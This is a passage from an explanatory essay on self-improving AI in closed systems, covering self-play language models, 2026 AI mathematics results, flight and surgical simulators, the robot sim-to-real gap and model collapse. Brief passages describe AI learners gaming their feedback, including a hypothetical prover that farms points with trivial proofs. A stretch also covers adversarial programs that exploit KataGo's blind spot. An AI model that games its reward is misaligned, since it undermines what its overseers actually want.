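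Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, tries to explain in general when this can work. He imagines a learner inside a closed system and an observer outside who judges the learner's performance. The observer's judgement cannot enter the system, so the system needs its own substitute, such as a score. Schaul argues that the learner can master any ability if three conditions hold. The *feedback* must be informative and match what the observer wants. The learner's experience must have broad enough *coverage* of the situations the observer cares about. The system must have enough *scale*, meaning memory and computing power.

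Feedback is the hardest condition to meet outside games. In chess, the score and the aim are the same. In most other tasks, a learner can raise its score in ways the observer would not want. Schaul points out that a closed system cannot correct this, because learning uses feedback to correct behaviour and has no means of correcting the feedback itself. The sealed AI that cures misdescribed patients has this problem.

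The coverage condition is harder to assess because "broad enough" is vague. If a system stops improving, one can always blame narrow coverage, so the condition predicts nothing. It is useful only if someone can identify the missing experience independently, as researchers later did with Go.

### Language models that set their own exercises

In 2025 several groups tried self-play with language models. Andrew Zhao and colleagues built a system called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents small programming puzzles and tries to solve them. A Python interpreter runs the code, so the feedback is reliable. The model gets no reward for inventing puzzles that it always or never solves, which pushes it towards ones it can learn from. Trained without human-written exercises, a 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of about 10 percentage points on coding and mathematics tests.

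Chengsong Huang and colleagues did something similar with mathematics questions in a system called R-Zero, but they had no interpreter to check the answers, so they treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Over three rounds, as the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. The model's test scores still rose, but a system whose feedback gets worse each round presumably can't improve for long. This contrast between the two systems is what one would expect from Schaul's feedback condition.

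Neither system was closed in the way AlphaZero was, because both started from models already trained on a huge amount of human text, and this makes their gains hard to interpret. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models random rewards for its answers to mathematics problems, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also relied mainly on Qwen models, so some of their improvement may have come from bringing out skills the models already had. The experiments were also too short to show whether the improvement could continue indefinitely.

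### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program was not good at Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings because its moves led KataGo into serious blunders.

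In the most effective trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring KataGo has made. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger to the ring until it is too late. Human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo this way. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against.

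KataGo had the complete rules, perfect feedback and a great deal of computing power, but its training lacked coverage. In self-play, both sides share the same habits, so if neither tries to build such loops, neither learns to defend against them. The researchers could identify the missing positions, which answers the worry that the coverage condition is empty.

The program that found KataGo's weakness also learned by playing Go on a computer, under the same rules, but against a fixed opponent that it was trained to exploit. Finding the weakness therefore required no information from outside the game, and a closed system with more varied players might have found it by itself.

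The weakness has been difficult to repair. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the loop. Even in a game with few rules, a program can be superhuman on average and still lose to a trick that an amateur can learn.

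### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics, like chess, requires no measurements. Mathematicians start from axioms and work out what follows, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step, just as a program can confirm a checkmate from the rules of chess. In 2024 Schaul used mathematics as his example of a closed system that might keep improving. A program would try to prove a collection of theorems and conjectures, earn a point for each proof that passed the checker, and keep useful intermediate results. Schaul imagined that it would eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

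An AI helped to prove it two years later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Others soon shortened it to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

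In September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. On 6 October the company published solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that most of the solutions were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription.

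AI systems improved at mathematics very quickly. In the middle of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students. By December 2026, the leading systems were superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

These results followed from axioms mathematicians had already accepted and required no new observations of nature. They are probably the strongest evidence so far that reasoning alone can produce an enormous amount of new knowledge. But that knowledge is about what follows from the axioms. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, is a fact about a set of equations, not about how closely real water follows them.

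### Did the systems do it without us?

AlphaZero learned without human games, but the mathematical systems were trained on a great deal of human mathematics. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The solutions also used two papers that had applied the technique, one of which he had co-written.

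The Riemann proof also builds on human work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge explaining that it derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who had dealt with an easier version of the problem. Alpöge chose the starting point by combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Singal explains in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the formal proof relies heavily on Mathlib, a large library of earlier proofs.

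So nobody has yet run Schaul's experiment. A program with only the axioms and a proof checker might in principle reach the same theorems, as AlphaZero reached the standard openings, but it would lack the goal that chess gave AlphaZero. A proof checker accepts "2 + 3 = 5" as readily as a deep theorem, so a program that earned a point for every new proof could collect points forever by adding larger and larger numbers. Schaul avoids this by giving the program a list of theorems and conjectures to work on, but if people wrote the list, the program already relies on some human culture.

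Even a good list may not capture what mathematicians want. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. In Schaul's terms, their objection is that a count of solved problems is the wrong feedback. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more optimistic. He knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things, some of them practical.

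### Tasks that nobody can check so easily

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Schaul's feedback condition would explain the difference. A program can attempt a million proofs overnight and find out which ones are valid, but it cannot test wedding plans this way because each test would require a real wedding.

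There is some evidence of such a gap inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and thinks one reason is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark. Real work may also be harder for other reasons, such as missing background information, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's capability.

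More tasks may also be checkable than it seems. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for any task with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, a system could improve a great deal on its own before it ran out of useful things to check.

Scientific theories are testable too, but a computer cannot do all of the testing. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens of AI output (a token is a word or part of one) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence by itself, since physicists have also failed to find one for about a century. Defector argues more convincingly that several theories can be mathematically possible, as Thomson's and Rutherford's models of the atom both were in 1910, and that only an experiment can then decide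 between them.

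## Pilots and robots: how far simulated practice carries over

A chess program practises the game it will later play, but a pilot in a simulator practises an imitation of flying, which is useful only if she then flies a real aeroplane better. Psychologists call the effect of practice on the real task *transfer*. It can be large or close to zero, and a bad simulator can make people worse. Unlike most of the disputes so far, a dispute about transfer allows a direct test, because an examiner can sit next to the pilot and see how she flies.

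### Hours on the ground and hours in the air

The usual measure is the *transfer effectiveness ratio*, which is the number of real hours saved divided by the number of simulator hours spent:

TER = (Y₀ − Yₓ) / X

Here Y₀ is how many hours of real flying students need without a simulator, and Yₓ is how many they need after X hours in one. A ratio of 1 means that an hour in the simulator replaces an hour in the air. A negative ratio means that students need more hours of real flying after using the simulator than they would have without it.

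Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. Then they counted the hours each successful student had flown before passing the final flight check.

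| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average hours flown | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the latest trainer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | | |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved 5.16 hours of flying, an average of 1.72 hours each. An hour in the trainer can save more than an hour of flying because an instructor on the ground can repeat a manoeuvre at once, without taxiing or climbing first. The next four hours saved only 1.64 hours, and the last four saved 0.69. The average saving was 0.68 hours of flying per trainer hour over all 11 hours, but only about 0.17 over the last four.

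An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor, and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22. Another trainer hour was therefore worth buying only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the time saved by each additional trainer hour fell below this level between the fourth and fifth hours. At these prices, training the average student cost about $999 with no trainer time, $934 with 3 hours and $1,010 with 11.

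The exact numbers are less certain than they look. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's learning curve reached the standard needed to pass. The averages were similar, but individual students varied so much that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The averages also exclude students who failed, and pass rates ranged from 59% to 93% across groups.

Transfer also depends on more than the machine. In 1969 the same researchers had found that 11 hours in a GAT-1 saved 11.0 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 on a similar measure in the later experiment. The difference could easily be chance, but they suspected that the instructors had lost enthusiasm for a trainer that was no longer new and often broke down. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years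 and found it difficult to draw clear conclusions about how best to use such devices. Results can differ widely even within one course. Students using a desktop trainer for instrument flying saved over 40% of their aeroplane time on some exercises but needed up to 25% more on others.

### What a simulator may replace

Aviation rules allow simulators to replace very little of a beginner's flying and much more of an expert's. In the United States, a private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight time, and normally only 2.5 of these can be in a simulator. For an instrument rating, which allows a pilot to fly in cloud, up to 20 of the 40 required instrument hours can be simulated, or 30 at certain training centres. An experienced airline pilot moving to a new type of airliner can do all the training and take the test in a top-grade simulator. Her first flight in the real aircraft may then carry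 paying passengers, with a supervising pilot beside her.

These differences make sense. A pilot in cloud has to rely on instruments, which a computer can reproduce very well. *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* quotes a 1992 definition from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that did not require one class of training device to have motion or a view outside. The experienced airline pilot already knows what flying feels like, so the simulator only has to teach her how the new aircraft differs.

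A simulator can also teach something false. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into another aircraft's wake soon after leaving New York. The first officer pushed hard on the left and right rudder pedals in turn until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. US investigators listed the airline's training programme among the contributing factors. In one simulator exercise, the software temporarily blocked the aeroplane's response to the controls until it had rolled steeply. The investigators thought this could have taught the first officer to react too aggressively and misled him about how the real aircraft would respond.

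Sometimes a simulator lacks a detail because nobody has measured it well. Simulator makers rely heavily on flight-test data, but test pilots had rarely taken airliners deep into a full stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift, so many simulators could not reproduce one accurately. When the FAA required airlines to start teaching full stalls by 2019, it also had to set new standards for the simulators.

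### Surgeons

Keyhole surgeons work with long instruments through small cuts, so when the hand moves left, the tip moves right. They must also judge depth from a screen. In 2002 Neal Seymour and colleagues tested whether a simulator could teach these skills. They randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training alone or standard training plus practice in virtual reality. Each resident then operated on a real patient's gallbladder, and examiners who did not know how each had trained counted the errors on video.

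The residents with virtual practice averaged 1.19 errors per operation, compared with 7.38 for the others, and worked 29% faster. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a review of such studies, also includes a 2004 trial by Grantcharov and colleagues, which tested 20 surgical trainees on real patients and found that virtual training reduced errors and improved speed and economy of movement.

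Trainees on Seymour's simulator practised holding and burning simple geometric shapes with simulated instruments. The program reproduced the movement of the instruments accurately but left out nearly everything else about an operation, including the gallbladder. A simulation may therefore need much less physical detail than one would think, provided it includes the details the skill depends on.

A 2013 Cochrane review by Myura Nagendran and colleagues covered eight trials with 109 trainees. The reviewers pooled operating times from three of the trials and found that virtual practice shortened operations by about 12 minutes compared with no extra training. They judged all eight trials to be at high risk of bias. The comparison also cannot separate the benefit of the simulator from the benefit of practising more, because the other trainees got no extra practice.

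Not every trial has found a large benefit. In *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021), 12 urology residents removed kidneys from live pigs. Those who had trained on the simulator were not significantly faster than those who had not, and did not score significantly higher on four of the five skills the examiners rated. But with so few residents, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement.

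### Where the reality gap comes from

A robot that has practised only in simulation lacks the lifelong experience of handling real objects that lets a surgical trainee ignore some of a simulator's mistakes. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the *reality gap*, and a few physical details cause much of it.

Friction is the easiest to calculate. To slide a block of mass m across a table, a robot must push with a force of at least μmg, where g is gravity and μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. For a 1-kilogram block, this force is 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 5.9 newtons if μ is 0.6. A robot that has learned to push with 5.4 newtons will move the block in a simulation where μ is 0.5, but fail on a real table where μ is 0.6.

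Contact is harder to simulate. When a finger touches a cup, the forces change within thousandths of a second and depend on how both surfaces deform. Simulators usually simplify this to keep the calculation fast and stable.

Delays matter too. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels a metre in 50 milliseconds, so a controller using a picture that old is steering from a position the drone has already left. Real sensors also make errors, while a simulated camera can report an object's exact position unless the programmer adds noise.

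These errors can compound. If a robot's first push leaves a cup slightly too far to the left, its next movement starts from a position it may never have practised. A weather forecaster can correct her program with new observations, but a robot that detects the error may not have learned how to correct it.

### Measuring, randomizing and correcting

The most direct remedy is to measure the real machine and change the simulator to match. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) did this at OpenAI for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one and recorded the joint positions. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent by roughly the same amount, but in the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bent first.

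They therefore added a missing tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers. Then they looked for the settings θ that made the average error as small as possible:

error(θ) = √( (1/N) Σ (q_real − q_sim(θ))² )

Here q_real and q_sim are the real and simulated joint positions at each of N moments. Better modelling of the joints significantly improved the hand's performance.

Measurement can never be complete, so the team also used *domain randomization*. Instead of training the robot in one simulation with the best guess for each setting, engineers train it in a great many, with different values for friction, weight, lighting and so on. The aim is to find the controller π with the highest average score:

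J(π) = average of R(π, θ) over θ drawn from P

where R(π, θ) is the controller's score in a simulation with settings θ, and P is the range of settings the engineers have chosen. If the real friction lies somewhere within that range, the robot should be able to cope with it even though nobody has measured it.

Choosing the range is difficult because one that is too narrow may miss the real value, while one that is too wide may make the task too hard to learn. OpenAI's program started with a single simulation and widened the range of a setting whenever the hand did well enough at the edges of that range. The controller also had a memory, so if a cube turned more stiffly than expected, it could adjust its next movements instead of using one cautious grip for every cube. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that the controller was learning this way while it worked.

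The controller trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation and never on the real hand. In six of ten real trials, the best version got at least halfway through solving a thoroughly scrambled cube, and in two of those it finished. Ordinary software chose the moves, and the hand only had to carry them out. Sensors built into the cube also helped, though their angle readings were off by about 6 degrees on average.

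A third remedy is to learn corrections from real data. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly in simulation. After the first round of training, they flew the drone on the real track and recorded how its motion and its position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. A program learned these differences as corrections:

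real acceleration ≈ simulated acceleration + learned correction

About 50 seconds of real flight provided enough data for the corrections. The researchers added these to the simulator and trained Swift a little longer. Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. But it had trained for only one track and depended on familiar conditions. The researchers noted that human pilots cope better when the lighting changes and can often carry on after a crash.

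### Robots with no real practice

Many robot companies avoid the reality gap by using real data from the start. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that a person remotely controls the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate recordings of these runs. This works well even for fiddly jobs such as inserting a key, but it takes a lot of human labour.

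*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that was trained without any data from real robots. It learned from 1.7 million demonstrations that scripted programs produced in simulated rooms. The researchers varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, weight, joint damping and camera position, and disturbed the simulated robot's movements so that the demonstrations would also show how to recover. In 120 real attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

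The robot did less well at opening doors. In nine real-world trials, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, although hardware faults made this a poor test.

The researchers attribute MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 (79.2% to 39.2%) to its training data, but most of the lead probably comes from MolmoBot's design. They also trained a model with the same design as π0, an older relative of π0.5, on their simulated data. That model did much better than the original π0, which supports the claim that the data were good, but it reached only 46.5%.

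MolmoBot also got some of its knowledge of the real world from images and text rather than physics equations, because it started from a model already trained on a large collection of them. The researchers froze the part that processes images so that training on artificial pictures would not spoil it. A robot can therefore learn what a real cup looks like from this earlier training, without any practice in the real world.

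The researchers also tested the models in simulated rooms that MolmoBot had not trained in. The tasks were not identical to the real ones, but the results are worth comparing:

| Model | Robot data used in training | Average success in simulation | Success with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 64.1% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | Real | 10.0% | 39.2% |

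The simulated tests ranked the three models correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between the first and the last. MolmoBot did about six times as well as π0.5 in simulation and about twice as well in reality. π0.5 had learned from real rooms, so it probably faced the reality gap in reverse when tested in simulated rooms that looked and behaved differently. Simulated tests can favour robots trained in similar simulations.

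Another robot learned partly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Skild AI reports that its S1 model can control a real robot playing football after more than 140 years of simulated self-play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the self-play came after drills based on human movements. Self-play supplies endless opponents, but it cannot correct a wrong value for the grip of a foot on grass, because both players use the same simulated grass.

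### What nobody thought to vary

Ranjay Krishna, who leads the MolmoBot team at Ai2, thinks the reality gap shrinks "when you dramatically expand the diversity of simulated environments, objects, and camera conditions". The results support this for picking up objects, but it is unclear how much diversity can achieve if the designers have overlooked something.

A robot's performance can depend both on factors the simulator includes and on factors its designers left out. Randomization gives the robot practice with many values of the included factors, but the omitted ones stay the same in every simulation. If nobody has programmed moving air, the robot can practise in a million versions of a room, with different friction and lighting, and never encounter a draught. Randomization can therefore prepare a robot for unknown values of known factors, but it doesn't ensure that the robot is ready for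 factors nobody thought to include, which is the problem Roush's programmer faced in 1910.

OpenAI's simulation of its robot hand originally modeled the fingers incorrectly. Two joints moved together whatever the friction was, so varying friction alone could not have made one bend before the other. The researchers discovered the mistake by recording the real hand, and then corrected the simulation.

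Robot companies have many similar stories, including some in Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation that assumed people would always walk to the nearest robot. Real people did not, which greatly affected how well the company's algorithms worked. Some older Agility Robotics robots occasionally shut down when they crouched because a chip was gradually bending out of position. Varying the weight of the boxes would not have revealed either problem.

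Fauna Robotics had a simpler problem. Its robot could walk on almost every surface, but it tripped on a carpet with extremely high friction, and the engineers then bought a lot of carpets. Friction is a familiar simulator setting, so training with a wider range of values might have helped, though the carpet's texture may also have mattered.

Randomization can also cover a factor the designers overlooked, if its effects are similar enough to those of the factors they varied. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn the cube when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although it had practised with neither. A glove changes the grip, and a controller that has learned to handle many kinds of grip may cope with it. But designers can't check this similarity for a factor they haven't thought of, except by trying the robot in the real world.

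### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers could let a program learn how the world behaves, so that they don't have to list all the relevant factors themselves. A *learned world model* is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a proposed action, and predicts what the camera will see next. Feeding each prediction back in produces an artificial video of what would happen if the robot carried out a series of actions. The robot can practise in this video or use it to compare plans.

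A neural network can learn how a towel folds from videos of towels, so nobody has to write an equation for it. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It predicts simplified descriptions of images rather than the full images, which takes less computing. After training, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data. Interest in such models has grown quickly. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Nvidia has enlisted several AI companies, including Skild AI, to develop open world models.

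In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported using its video model Veo to test robots. Researchers compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the company's robot software and five tasks. Veo could predict which versions would do better. This is useful for choosing between versions, since trying every one on real robots is slow.

Learned world models have a great advantage over hand-written simulators: they can include factors that no programmer has thought of, provided the recordings show the effects of those factors. But video doesn't record how hard a finger is pressing, and a collection of successful demonstrations contains few failures, such as broken plates. A network trained on it might predict that a clumsy grasp will succeed, because nearly all the grasps in the videos do. A robot that practises with this network could then learn clumsy grasps.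 As with the AI weather models whose training data contained no strong hurricanes, the remedy is to record more of the missing cases.

### A real factory and a simulated home

Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026 that humanoid robots running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time.

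Simulation helped train the robots. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, turned camera recordings of a real scene into a detailed virtual copy and generated thousands of practice runs in it. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) adds that the company combined these runs with real demonstrations and also used 5,000 hours of touch data. The factory result is therefore evidence for combining real and simulated practice.

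The 96% came from tests on real brackets, so it already includes the effects of friction, delays, worn bins and anything else the designers overlooked. It may still be too low for some factories. If each bracket had a 96% chance of being right, and errors were independent, all ten brackets in a tray would be right only 66% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be hard to eliminate.

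Two weeks later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It got perfect scores for playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart.

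Housework was much harder. Nine models had 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher and got only five dishes into the rack. None of them put any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in every successful attempt to carry a box to a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

The gap between 96% and 61% doesn't show that robots do better in reality than in simulation, because the factory robots had weeks of extra training for one job, while Astra had a few attempts at each of ten. More importantly, nobody knows how Astra's 61% would change with a real robot. Squeezing a box might work less well if real cardboard bends or slips, but some failures might be partly due to the simulator, since cloth is difficult to simulate.

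Even within simulation, results with a simplified body can overstate what a model can do with a more realistic one. Robots' Last Exam, another test from November 2026, tested models on whole jobs such as preparing a drink. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs when it controlled grippers that could float freely. When the models had to control a simulated robot with arms, joints and a limited reach, all nine failed every job.

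Performance also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. The models in Artificial Analysis's test also had a separate controller to keep the robot balanced. In a test with real robot arms by the evaluation group Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. When software let the same model send several commands without waiting for a new answer each time, it succeeded with the same bottles in all 10 attempts, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

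## Language models fed on their own output: being cut off from culture

A poor simulator leaves out physical detail that a robot needs to learn, but engineers can supply it by recording the real world. Heylighen thought that a sealed mind would also lack a living culture and would stagnate without one, while Chalmers replied that designers could simulate the culture too. Language models allow a partial test of this dispute because they learn mostly from human writing and can also produce their own. Researchers can replace some or all of the human writing in a model's training data with model-written text and measure what happens.

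A culture supplies at least three things that such a model might lack: past findings (such as long division or the boiling point of water), new findings as they are made, and other people who correct one's mistakes. A mind could lose one of these and keep the others.

### Why rare words disappear first

Suppose a language model learns from a million words of human text in which "quokka" appears exactly once. Suppose also that it learns perfectly, so it gives "quokka" a probability of one in a million. The model then writes a million words, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that "quokka" is missing from them is

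(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If "quokka" is missing from the second model's training text, that model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model will ever write it. The word might instead appear two or three times, and on average it still appears once. But it can lose those extra copies in the next round, while its disappearance would be permanent, so the vocabulary shrinks over time and the remaining words make up the lost words' share of the text.

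Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens. If a rare word appears λ times in the human text, the chance that it is still in use after k generations is about

1 − e^(−λg_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

Putting in some numbers gives:

| Appearances in the human text | Chance of survival after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
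|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Common words are unlikely to disappear for a very long time. Variation in measurements also shrinks slowly. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 heights and then draws 100 new heights from it, the spread eventually shrinks to nothing, but typically takes about 140 generations to halve.

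*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. This is expected from the data-processing inequality, which implies that each generation of text can carry no more information about human writing than the one before it. Some of that information is also lost in each generation through random sampling.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

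Real models also make mistakes in learning, so they can deteriorate faster than this. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. It measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

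Training on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then had it write a 64-token continuation for every 64-token passage, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

With none of the original articles kept in the training data, the models' perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the originals, the models got only slightly worse.

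The decline is easier to see in the text itself. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about churches. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models wrote more of the sentences that the original model was most likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. They had lost rare material and picked up their predecessors' errors.

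The conditions were harsh, though. The model was very small even for 2024, and it generated text with *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random. This probably removed rare material faster than random sampling would have. The more important question is why anyone would throw away the human text.

### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new machine-written pages on the internet join the old human ones instead of replacing them. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous collection, predictions got worse with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to the collection instead, predictions stayed as good or improved.

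They also proved a result for *linear models*, which predict a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Call the error after the first round 1 unit. After n rounds, the error is then

- n, if each batch of data replaces the last
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if all the data accumulate

After 100 rounds the first error is 100, while the second stays below about 1.64 for any number of rounds. By the hundredth round, the newest batch makes up only a hundredth of the data, so its errors hardly matter.

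Accumulation helps because it keeps the original data, not just because it provides more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but making each artificial batch larger than the last. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only 5.2 after 100 rounds but has no upper limit. Their language models also got worse this way, though more slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the experiment's "original" stories, at a kindergarten reading level, which makes them odd evidence in a debate about human culture. The experiment shows that keeping an original collection works, but such simple stories contain few rare things to lose. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly even when all the photographs were kept, and the artificial faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without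 Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating a lot of artificial data leads to a worse final model than training on real data alone.

Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on artificial data, which fits both sets of experiments, but adds that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. That seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but much of the conflict is over the definition of collapse. They use the term only when the error keeps growing, while others use it for any loss of performance. A model that stays a little worse than it would have been, but never deteriorates further, has collapsed only under the second definition.

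It is still unclear how much human text is enough. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a small, fixed share of it to each round does not stop the decline, but adding enough does. The 10% used in the Wikipedia experiment may therefore only have slowed the damage, and nine generations are too few to tell. Commercial models have improved greatly while the web has filled with machine-written text, so mixing human and machine-written text is not usually catastrophic.

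### Tasmania

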